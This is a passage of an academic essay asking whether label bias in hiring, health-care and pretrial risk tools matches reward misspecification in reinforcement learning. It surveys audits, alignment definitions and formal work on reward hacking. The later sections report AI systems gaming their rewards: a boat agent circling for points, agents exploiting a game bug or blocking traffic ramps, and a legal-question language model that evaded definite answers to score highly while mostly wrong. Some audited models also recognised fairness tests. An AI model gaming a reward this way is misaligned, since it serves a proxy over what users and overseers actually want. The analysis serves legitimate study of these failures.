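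A model that only scores how closely an applicant resembles the 100 people hired would penalise "women's" because the word is rare on those résumés, even though the company treated men and women alike. A sample with equal numbers of men and women would remove this penalty. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* favours this type of explanation, arguing that software which looks for résumés like those in its training data will reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. Christian's description of the filter as matching applicants to engineers already hired also supports it. If these accounts are right, Amazon's best-known failure was at least partly a sampling problem.

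Another reason not to rest premise 1 on this case is that the tool may well have failed at its training objective, whereas premise 1 is about models that meet theirs. Dastin's sources said that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and that its results were almost random by the time Amazon gave up on it.

### Learning from past selection

*Hiring as Exploration* offers much better evidence, because it compares different ways of learning from a company's records. The Fortune 500 company received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, data science and similar fields between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and 90% of the interviews did not lead to a hire.

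Li and colleagues trained a supervised model to predict whether an interview would end in a hire, using the 2,617 applicants from before 2018 whom recruiters had interviewed. They excluded applicants who were not interviewed so that a recruiter's rejection would not count as evidence that an applicant was weak. They then used the model to choose among the 39,947 later applicants, filling as many interview places as the recruiters had.

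They also built a model that explores. It belongs to a family of methods called contextual bandits, which are a simple relative of reinforcement learning. The model acts by choosing people to interview, and it receives a reward when the company hires one of them. Its score for an applicant is

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B(X)

where B(X) is a bonus that grows as the applicant's features become more unusual compared with the training data. An applicant with an uncommon background can therefore get an interview partly because the company would learn something from it. The bonus shrinks as similar applicants accumulate in the data.

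| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of people selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of people selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of people selected who are hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The hire rates for the two models are estimates, since nobody knows how interviews would have gone for applicants who never had one. Li and colleagues estimated the rates from similar applicants who were interviewed, giving extra weight to the types that recruiters usually turned away. This works only if recruiters saw nothing important that the data omit. The company happened to assign applicants to screeners at random, which allowed a check. If recruiters had extra insight, the people chosen by strict screeners should have done better than those chosen by lenient ones, and they did not.

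The most important result for premise 1 comes from a third model, which Li and colleagues trained to predict the recruiters' interview decisions. Given one applicant who got an interview and one who didn't, this imitating model ranked them correctly 77% of the time. (The supervised model managed 64% on its own task of predicting hires.) But among people who had interviews, the imitating model's scores had a very weak, slightly negative relation to being hired. When the two models disagreed about whom to select, the company had hired 5–8% of the imitating model's choices, compared with 17–20% of the supervised model's. So a model can reproduce a company's past decisions quite accurately while doing little to serve their purpose.

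This comparison treats being hired as the true target, but hiring is also a decision. Li and colleagues accept that managers may be biased and present their results as a test against the company's own preferences. A company presumably wants people who do the job well, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings, which were themselves managers' opinions. In this small and unusual group, people the imitating model scored highly were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating. The supervised model's scores were positively correlated with top ratings, but that could easily be chance.

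The fall from 9.4% to 4.2% has several possible causes, so it does not measure label bias. Managers may have been less willing to hire Black and Hispanic interviewees, there may have been too little data on such applicants, or these applicants may have been less likely to accept an offer. The exploring model's results suggest that a lack of data was part of the problem. Among borderline applicants, whose interviews depended on getting a lenient screener, those with high exploring scores were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

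Exploration fills in missing labels without correcting wrong ones. If prejudiced managers make the final choice, an exploring model will learn their prejudice more precisely. The company's hiring decisions are the label for the supervised model and the reward for the exploring one, so a fault in those decisions would affect both. This slightly supports Christian's view that label problems and reward problems are related.

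### Screening by language models

An employer can paste a résumé and a job description into a general-purpose language model and ask for a score. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many government agencies and small companies do this without adapting the model, though they have no firm statistics. The model's makers trained it to predict text and then adjusted its behaviour in post-training, possibly without ever using hiring labels. In that case, if it treats equally qualified applicants unequally, the cause must be something other than a company's biased hiring records.

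The evidence on hiring bias in language models has changed quickly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with names common among white Americans 2.12 percentage points more often than those with names common among Black Americans. Human employers showed a gap of 1.6 points in the field experiment on which the study was modelled. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and nine of them favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that favoured men.

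Imitation could explain the 2023 result, since the text people write reflects how they treat one another, but it is much harder to explain the reversal that way. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training first pushed the models past neutrality and later brought some of them back. This is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from the effects of other changes between releases.

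Other researchers report different patterns. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) says that Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) found higher scores for women's names and lower scores for Black men's names. Roy and colleagues tested four models on names that signal race, ethnicity or Indian caste and found little or no bias. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) examined 12 model versions and reported progress but also persistent problems, notably with educational background.

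Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, including a slight advantage for Black names in the ratings. When asked to rank four identical applications with different names, the models always declared a tie. But they also declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby, and when asked the purpose of such requests, they usually said it was to test fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings that mixed stronger and weaker applications. In these, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured, and perhaps more.

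A name is also a weak signal of a candidate's group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements in experiments on six models with downloadable weights. Assertive, "agentic" wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered those of non-white candidates. The main cause of bias was an explicit statement of the candidate's group, which is absent from tests that vary only names. The audits therefore show that the size and direction of bias depend on the model and on how researchers test for it, not that current models are free of bias.

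Past hires would be a poor standard for judging these systems, because the test would then use the decision label again. Castleman and colleagues avoided this by testing nine models available in 2025 on pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the relevant qualifications of the other, plus more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time on average, but many models fell below 95%. Models also did not reliably abstain when two candidates were equally qualified. In some occupations, such as software engineering, certain models favoured Black and female candidates.

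None of this supports premise 1. A system can show label bias in hiring only if it learned from hiring records, and these systems may not have. If an employer fine-tuned a language model on its own past hires, the label would again be a hiring decision, and what *Hiring as Exploration* found about imitation would again be relevant. Post-training often uses human ratings, which can be biased labels of another kind, but the auditors did not trace any screening error to them.

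### Health spending as a measure of need

The best case for premise 1 comes from medicine. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such software is used on about 200 million people a year.

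*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their health-care costs for the next. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Unlike most outside investigators, they also had the software's inputs and training objective, and each patient's later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results.

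The averages show the problem with using spending as a label for illness. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients (1.90 each, compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540). They made fewer routine outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the low spending to unequal access to care. Software that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. The average scores of Black and white patients were nearly the same, at the 52nd and 50th percentiles.

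The researchers then found that the software was not calibrated by race when the outcome was illness instead of spending. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is a projection from the hospital's records, not a trial result, but the researchers observed the gap in illness directly.

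The spending records were accurate, since insurers know what they paid. This differs from rearrest, where the gap between the label and actual reoffending arises because some crimes go unrecorded. By some measures of predictive accuracy, spending even looked like a good proxy for health, which helps explain why developers across the industry chose it.

Choosing another label makes a large difference. As Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recount, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that predicting a more direct measure of medical need, instead of spending, can improve both accuracy and equity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a similar effect, using a metric of how readily a model can learn from each group's data. When total cost determined which patients counted as high-risk, Black and white patients in that category differed by 0.47 on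 the metric. When the number of active chronic conditions determined it, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. (Whether such a repair shows that the original fault lay in the data is a separate dispute.)

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues instead kept spending as the label and changed the inputs. They used synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released, which imitates the statistical patterns of the real records to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 predictors covering current health, demographics and past spending, and a simpler model used only the 128 that describe current health. They trained both to predict future spending, then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

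The simpler model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size tested, and it enrolled more Black patients. This is probably because past spending helps predict future spending partly by reflecting access to care, which has little to do with illness. Without past spending as an input, the forecast has to depend on how ill people are. The paper's theorem about extra inputs describes this effect. Unlike the felony data, the health data included a measure of the true target.

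That measure exists because illness can be measured without using spending. A blood test shows high blood sugar whatever the patient's care has cost, and Black patients at the hospital had higher average blood sugar and blood pressure. Counts of chronic illness probably miss some people with poor access to care, because a doctor has to see a patient before making a diagnosis, so the true gap may be wider than the recorded one. But the errors in diagnoses are at least partly separate from the errors in spending.

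Reoffending has no equivalent check. Hiring has a different problem, because no one can measure how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job. An employer could find out by hiring some applicants its model ranks low, but that costs money, and someone would still have to judge their work.

For premise 1, the health-care case therefore provides an independent check on software in real use, which courtroom tools cannot. The software performed acceptably on its label but poorly on medical need. Medical need, however, only approximates the health systems' goal. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes aim to help the patients who would benefit most, and that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. If extra nursing cannot help a very ill patient, a model that correctly predicts illness would still select that patient, and a hospital that wants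 to improve health would waste a place.

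## Whose intention sets the true target

Hospitals buy software to find patients with complex needs because they want to help sick people, so software that ranks patients by spending misses part of what they wanted. Critics can deny that courts are in the same position. If a county asks a vendor for a forecast of new arrests and gets an accurate one, it has what it asked for, and anyone who thinks it should care about crime instead disagrees with its choice of aim. On this view there is no specification gap, because a gap requires somebody whose intention the objective fails to capture.

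The objection is right about some users. A sheriff who has to staff a jail next month wants a forecast of arrests, and a complete record of crime would be little use to him. Whether it is right about courts depends on what courts and their suppliers want.

### The outcome in manuals and statutes

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores defendants on nine factors, such as age and past convictions, to assess their risk of "new criminal activity". *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), a manual for the tool, defines this as an arrest for an offence that can carry jail time. The defined outcome is therefore an action by police, although its name describes the defendant's conduct.

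By May 2020 the outcome had been renamed. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the organisation that publishes the tool's documentation, calls it "new criminal arrest". The table that converts a defendant's points into a score from 1 to 6 stayed the same. The new name is more accurate, and it supports the objection, because a supplier who promises to forecast arrests and does so has misled nobody.

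The people behind the tool have wider aims, though. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* puts community safety first among the interests of the places that use the tool. Evaluators don't always describe it as predicting arrests either. *Failure to Appear and New Criminal Activity* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and Guerin, 2020) says the PSA estimates whether a defendant in New Mexico "will commit a new crime".

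The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) contains a similar ambiguity. It requires counties to check how accurately their tools assess the risk to public safety from "the commission of a new criminal offense". It also calls for the percentage of released people whom prosecutors do not charge with a new offence, and the number whom police arrest for one. The stated concern is whether people commit new offences, but officials can count only charges and arrests.

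The state's judges seem to agree. In 2020, a working group of judges and court executives asked for research into "alternate proxies for new crime", which implies that arrest is already a proxy. *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023), a report to legislators from the Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, repeats the request. It adds that judges should decide which outcomes the tools measure, and that researchers could build tools closer to judges' own concept of public safety.

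Agencies may use arrests mainly because they have the records. In *Recidivism*, guidance from John Jay College in New York, Das and Butts (2026) find no universal standard for measuring a return to crime. Police track rearrests, probation offices track revoked supervision, and prison administrators track readmissions. "Agencies monitor whatever data they can readily access," they write. The choice of measure affects the result, because a jurisdiction that counts only new felony convictions will report less recidivism than one that counts any new conviction. Das and Butts point out that all the usual official indicators track the justice system rather than change in the individual.

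To test whether a court wants arrests predicted for their own sake, we can imagine that its county's police stop making any. A forecast of zero risk for every defendant would then be perfectly accurate. That forecast would satisfy a sheriff who has a jail to staff, but not a judge who has to protect the public. So most courts probably intend something that rearrest doesn't capture, even where the contract mentions only arrests.

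### A vendor who is content with rearrest

Some definitions of alignment make the vendor's intention decisive. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) defines the alignment problem as how to build AI systems that try to do what their designers want. A system is aligned if its designer is happy with its goals. Dung treats whose values a system should ultimately serve as a separate question, the "ethical alignment problem". An AI system that faithfully serves a malicious designer is therefore aligned in this sense, however much harm it does.

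This is hard to apply to a risk score, because a formula with a few weights hardly has goals. Dung deliberately defines goals broadly, so that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Dung concedes that goals are harder to specify for systems that learn from labels, but thinks they would depend on the training task. For a courtroom tool, that task is to predict rearrest.

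A vendor who wants to predict rearrest therefore has an aligned tool. If the court that buys it wants to know about crime, the court has bought the wrong product, and the defendants' complaint is ethical or political. This would weaken Christian's thesis, because fitting a formula to arrest records is a routine technical task, and label bias would then have almost nothing in common with the problem of getting an advanced system to reliably pursue any chosen goal.

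But if the designers want the tool to predict crime, it is misaligned by Dung's own test, because it pursues something they do not want. Whether the tool is misaligned therefore depends on what the designers want, which no one can determine from the data or the weights. Changing "activity" to "arrest" in a manual doesn't settle it either, since people can rename an outcome without changing what they hope to learn from it.

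Many designers probably fall between these cases. They would prefer to predict crime but know they can't observe it, so they accept arrests as the best available stand-in. They are happy with the tool's goal as a compromise, and Dung's test doesn't distinguish this from wanting the goal outright. A specification gap doesn't depend on whether they are happy with the goal, because the gap remains even when everyone involved knows about it and accepts it.

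Dung has a good reason for separating the question of how to make a system pursue a goal from the question of whose goals it should pursue. Choosing goals for a powerful system achieves little if nobody can make the system pursue them. The separation is less useful for risk scores, where the technical step is easy and most of the dispute is about whose goals to choose.

### Buyers and the people they score

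LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, rejects the separation. He borrows a framework from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee. Problems can arise when the two want different things or when the agent knows things the principal doesn't. LaCroix treats people as the principal and an AI system as the agent, and locates misalignment on three axes.

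The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal objective captures what its principals want. The information axis concerns how well they can observe, understand and verify what it does. The principals axis concerns whose wants count. LaCroix includes both the companies, regulators and users who make or run a system ("shareholders") and the people it affects ("stakeholders"). Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others.

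LaCroix's main example is predictive policing, in which software suggests where police should patrol. He charitably supposes that the aim is to reduce crime. Developers replace that aim with a forecast of where crime will happen, and since they can't observe future crime, they train the forecast on past arrests. The fault here is on the objectives axis. He argues that arrests measure police activity better than they measure crime, and that the forecasts shape the next round of arrests, as Christian also warned.

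The principals axis answers the objection. Suppose a police department wants only more arrests. Its software then has no fault on the objectives axis for the department. But residents are principals too, and the software doesn't serve them. In LaCroix's view, a system can be well aligned for one principal and misaligned for another, and it makes no sense to call a sufficiently complex system aligned without naming the principals.

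The example of the two invented areas, where defendants reoffend equally often but police rearrest twice as many in the second, shows how this works for a risk score. Suppose the county's officials mainly want to avoid headlines about released defendants getting arrested again. A model that predicts rearrest serves them well, because releasing people from the first area produces fewer such headlines. Making the model more accurate would help the officials further but would not help defendants in the second area.

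LaCroix's account risks counting too much as misalignment. A defendant who intends to rob someone next week wants to go home, and a perfect forecast of crime would count against him. That is a conflict of interests, but it would be odd to call it a failure of the tool. The defendants in the second area have a better complaint, because their scores are high for reasons unrelated to their behavior. Distinguishing the two complaints requires deciding which interests deserve weight. LaCroix leaves this to institutions, through consultation, oversight and ways to contest decisions, and gives no rule for ranking the claims.

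He is also too pessimistic about measurement. He argues that nobody can measure how misaligned a proxy is when the objective is sufficiently complex, because a reliable measure of the gap would already provide a better proxy. Obermeyer's team measured such a gap, at least roughly, by comparing spending with chronic illness, and illness then served as a better label. An expensive check on a small sample can also reveal a gap, even if it produces too little data to train on.

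His case against treating alignment as a technical problem plus a choice of values is stronger. He argues that both parts concern the objective and that neither covers conflicts over who has the authority to choose it or who can inspect the result. Evidence from California supports him. Counties there must test their tools, but the Judicial Council found that the law gives them no guidance on what to do when the results are unsatisfactory. Often they can only keep the tool or drop it.

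This partly changes the comparison with reinforcement learning. The researchers who built the circling bicycle designed the agent, used it and were the only people with a stake in it, so nobody disputes what they wanted. Different people design courtroom risk scores, use them and are affected by them, and the same would be true of an advanced system that millions of people use. LaCroix predicts that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread more widely and affect more varied groups. He offers this as a structural claim and does not test it. If he is right, risk scores resemble advanced AI more closely than the bicycle does in this respect.

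What even a single principal wants is ambiguous. Philosophers who write about alignment distinguish a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. A judge might instruct a developer to predict arrests while intending to learn about crime. Her continued use of the tool might seem to reveal a preference for arrest forecasts, but not if her only alternative is no tool at all. Her informed preference might be to correct the scores, if she learned that police in one town make arrests twice as often for the same offence. Her interests, such as keeping her job, may favour detaining anyone whose release could embarrass her. Her values may forbid detaining someone for a crime that hasn't happened yet.

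### Whether anyone should use such forecasts

That last possibility calls the whole practice into question. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. This category includes COMPAS and the hospital software. It excludes predictive policing, because its decisions concern places, and models that imitate past human decisions, such as the model of recruiters' choices in *Hiring as Exploration*.

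Wang and colleagues collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely. They list seven recurring flaws, only one of which is a mismatch between the label and what people care about. They also warn that the developer's goals may differ from society's, as when police want to issue more speeding tickets and the public wants safer roads.

Even with a perfect label, an accurate forecast may not lead to a good decision, because the decision can change the outcome. For example, setting higher bail for a defendant with a high risk score can make that person more likely to reoffend. A court that wants less crime could therefore predict crime perfectly and still use the predictions in a way that increases it. The true target may be something people want to achieve, and accurate predictions alone don't achieve it.

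Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that institutions should not use them unless developers can justify them. This would shift the burden of proof from critics, who currently have to show that a tool does harm. The claim is about what institutions owe to the people they judge, so it does not depend on whether a vendor is satisfied with rearrest as the target.

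Wang and colleagues also judge the approach by its designers' own aims, arguing that the flaws undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise. This charge comes first in the abstract of the journal version, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), where they write that the concerns cause the approach "to fail on its own terms". A vendor who promises only a forecast of arrests can escape part of that charge, but must still justify using the forecast to detain people.

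The Judicial Council replies that California's constitution already requires judges to consider a defendant's criminal record, with or without a tool. Rejecting tools, it argues, might leave the bias in place and make it harder to see, because nobody collected the data needed to measure bias in the earlier system. This is a good argument for comparing tools with the alternatives before banning them, but it does less to justify any particular tool, since the constitution tells judges to consider the protection of the public and a forecast of arrests may be a poor guide to that.

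### One county under each definition

Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, uses the PSA. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2023) followed 1,761 releases there between July 2020 and January 2022 and compared the scores with several outcomes. COMPAS scored about 0.69 on ranking accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Outcome before the case ended | Share of releases | Ranking accuracy | Council's rating |
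|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 47.5% | 0.729 | Excellent |
| New arrest leading to charges | 17.4% | 0.661 | Good |
| New arrest leading to conviction | 12.8% | 0.658 | Good |
| New violent arrest | 14.3% | 0.595 | Fair |

The first three rows use the same score for the same people, yet nearly half of the releases count as failures by one standard and about one in six by the next. The fall in accuracy means less than it seems to, because accuracy would have dropped to about 0.65 even if prosecutors had charged a random 37% of the people police rearrested, and because court records are incomplete. The violent-arrest row uses a separate yes-or-no flag, so its lower figure may come partly from the cruder scale and partly from an inability to predict, which Dung distinguishes from misalignment.

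The tool does well if its target is what the developers instructed it to predict, which is new arrests. By Dung's definition, it is aligned if its designers are content with predicting arrests, and misaligned if they want to know who commits crimes. The statute refers to the commission of an offence, and the tool's performance on that target is unknown because every outcome in the table begins with an arrest.

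How the tool rates on LaCroix's objectives axis depends on whether the county wants fewer arrests or less crime. On the information axis, it does fairly well because state law makes counties publish the factors and weights, but badly because nobody can verify who reoffended. The results for defendants depend on which outcome is measured. Hispanic and white defendants with equal scores had similar rates of new arrest, but Hispanic defendants may have been less likely to face new charges. That was the only significant difference among five outcomes, so it could be chance. The council did not test the scores for Black defendants because it required more than 200 releases and they accounted for only 128.

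Under Wang and colleagues' proposed standard, Sonoma should not use the tool until its developers or the county can justify it, and an "excellent" rating on new arrests would not be enough. A complete record of who committed crimes in Sonoma would answer the statutory question, but someone would still have to decide whether the designers' wishes, the county's or the defendants' should set the target, and whether the county should detain anyone based on a forecast.

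## Reward misspecification and how far it matches label bias

Suppose a court, its vendor and the people it judges all agree that a risk score should predict crime, but the score is trained on rearrest. Whether it fails in the same way as an agent with a bad reward is partly a mathematical question. Researchers who study such agents have defined exactly what makes a reward bad, so we can check whether the score fits that definition.

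### Two rewards that disagree

The standard illustration is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that also appears in Christian's book. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they trained an agent on the score. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them each time. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

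A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and its return is the total reward it collects on average, often with later rewards counted for less. The true reward, R, scores what the designers want, while training uses a proxy reward, R′. A policy π has return J(π) under R and J′(π) under R′. The proxy is misspecified if J′ ranks some policies differently from J.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the dangerous case. R and R′ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π₁ and π₂ such that

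J′(π₂) > J′(π₁) and J(π₂) < J(π₁)

Moving from π₁ to π₂ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In CoastRunners, π₁ is racing to the finish and π₂ is circling in the lagoon.

Bad behaviour alone doesn't prove that the reward is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, describes an agent in a simple world with pits. With a reward of 5 for falling into a pit, the agent headed for the pits even though another policy would have earned more, because it had learned badly. With a reward of 20, falling into the nearest pit was the best policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. Because the two agents looked the same from outside, finding the fault requires checking whether the reward favoured the bad behaviour. The boat's reward did, since circling earned more than anyone could earn by completing the course in the normal way. Amazon's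 résumé filter may not pass this check, because its nearly random results suggest that it never learned its objective.

Hackable pairs of proxy and true reward are very common. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two plans in the opposite order from the owner. But this depends on the robot having only eight fixed plans, one for each combination of rooms. Suppose it can also clean just the attic, on nine days out of ten. The second proxy scores this plan 0.9 and cleaning only the kitchen every day 0, but the owner values them at 0.9 and 1.

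Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an agent can vary its probabilities of acting by small amounts in every direction, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies the same. The result still holds even if the agent is limited to policies that do well on the proxy, or to policies with very little randomness.

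The reasoning is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the proxy never reverses the true ranking, and the agent uses the coin to choose between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. For any other policy, some weighting of the coin gives the same true return, and some weighting gives the same proxy return. If those weightings differed, a weighting halfway between them would beat the other policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which is a reversal. The two weightings must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies the same way.

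For a finite list of policies the result is more encouraging, because some useful proxy that isn't hackable always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a technical condition on the list.)

Almost any proxy is hackable in this sense, so knowing that a proxy is hackable doesn't help much in predicting what will happen in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since an agent may never find the policy that exploits the gap. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine deliberately faulty rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood-sugar control. The true reward fell in five of the nine.

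### A risk score as a one-step policy

A risk score doesn't act on its own, but a court that detains the highest scorers is following a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. The court sees the facts about each defendant, chooses to detain or release, and the episode ends after that one decision.

In this example, two areas have 1,000 released defendants each. In area A, 24% would reoffend and an offence leads to arrest 25% of the time, so police would rearrest 6%. In area B, 20% would reoffend and an offence leads to arrest 50% of the time, so police would rearrest 10%. The court has room to detain 100 people. For simplicity, we assume that detention prevents exactly the offences and arrests that would otherwise have happened, and that the model's only input is each person's area.

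| Whom the court detains | Rearrests prevented | Reoffenders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people at random | about 8 | about 22 |
| The 100 with the highest rearrest risk (all from B) | 10 | 20 |
| 100 people from A | 6 | 24 |

Moving from random selection to the score raises the proxy return from 8 to 10 and lowers the true return from 22 to 20, which meets the definition. If a share p of the detained people come from area B, the court prevents 6 + 4p rearrests and stops 24 − 4p reoffenders. Each step toward the model's advice therefore lowers the true return by as much as it raises the proxy return, even though the model's forecasts of rearrest are perfectly accurate.

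Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call Skalse and colleagues' standard for a safe proxy too restrictive, because only a rescaled version of the true reward can meet it. They also argue that a definition of reward hacking should exclude unreasonable proxies. An agent that optimizes the exact opposite of the true reward will do badly on the true one, but they don't count this as reward hacking, because the opposite was never a good proxy. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

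The detention example also meets this definition, with random selection as the base policy. The correlation between the two rewards is about 0.94, and optimizing the proxy reduces the true return. But the correlation is that high mainly because both rewards are zero for the 1,900 people the court releases. Among the people it detains, the area with the higher proxy reward has the lower true reward. Whether the example counts as reward hacking also depends on the base policy. If judges already detained people only from area B, using the score would change nothing, so there would be no reward hacking.

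### What the match requires

Label bias matches reward misspecification only when someone acts on the score. The sheriff who uses a forecast of arrests to staff a jail isn't choosing whom to detain, so there are no two detention policies that a bad label could rank in the wrong order. The health-care test by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues is closer to the court's case, because a programme with limited places must choose among patients. Selecting patients with their simpler model and selecting them with the model that included past spending are probably a hackable pair, with spending as the proxy reward and medical need as the true one.

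The error also has to be systematic. If an offence led to arrest 25% of the time in both areas, police would rearrest 6% in A and 5% in B. Each group's rearrest rate would be a quarter of its reoffending rate, so the court would correctly detain people from A.

Even systematic error in a label doesn't lower the true return unless it changes the ranking. In the earlier example, 20% of defendants reoffend in both areas, but police rearrest 5% in one and 10% in the other. Detaining 100 people from the second area raises the number of rearrests prevented from an average of 7.5 to 10. The true return, which is the number of reoffenders stopped, stays at 20 however the 100 people are chosen, even though the label is badly biased.

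The ranking reverses when one area has more reoffending and the other has more rearrest. In the detention example, the arrest rate is twice as high in B, so the ranking is wrong whenever A's reoffending rate is between 20% and 40%. If more than 40% reoffended in A, police would rearrest more people there despite catching a smaller share of reoffenders. A twofold difference in arrest rates is realistic, since Memphis and Nashville differed by about that much for simple assault. Arrest records can't show whether real reoffending rates fall inside that range.

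Pan and colleagues divide misspecified rewards into three types, and rearrest can fit all three. "Ontological" misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, as when a traffic agent's reward counts average speed instead of commuting time. Using arrests to measure crime does the same. "Scope" misspecification means measuring over too narrow a domain, as when records cover only crimes known to police. "Misweighting" means counting the right things in the wrong proportions, as when a tool treats all new arrests alike but the court cares mainly about violence.

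In their experiments, the true reward fell in three of the four ontological cases, one of the four misweighted cases, and the only case of misspecified scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the types, but they give some reason to worry more about measuring arrests instead of crime than about weighting arrests badly.

### What the match leaves out

The court in the example makes one kind of choice from a fixed set of options, whereas the boat made a long series of choices that each changed its position. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this difference matters with a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy can stay close to the base policy at every step, giving only slightly less insulin each time, and still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general,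 limiting how far an agent's choices differ from the base policy at each step can't guarantee that the true reward won't fall. This difficulty disappears in a one-step problem, because small changes have no later steps in which to accumulate.

Detention affects later behaviour and arrest records, but ordinary training on a fixed set of past cases never rewards the model for producing such effects. The boat's training, by contrast, rewarded each return to the lagoon. DeepMind (2020) describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which an agent receives for steps toward a goal, and notes that such rewards can change which policy is best. The bicycle's points for progress had the same effect. Rearrest labels have no equivalent, because the model can't return to a past case and collect the reward again.

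A designer can also list everything the court might do with a score, though perhaps not every consequence. The designers of the other systems could not list everything their agents might do. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, an agent that controls a few self-driving cars receives a reward for average speed. Its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Speed looked like a good proxy for short journeys because human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps. In Pan and colleagues' Atari game, some agents exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting.

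These differences don't always occur together. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions with a reward for surface features of its answers and no penalty for declining to commit. The best policy under any such reward is to avoid giving a definite answer, and the model learned to do so. One of its scores ended near 0.99 even though almost all its answers were wrong. The model answered each question only once, so the opportunity for hacking came from the enormous range of possible answers, whereas a risk score is a single number.

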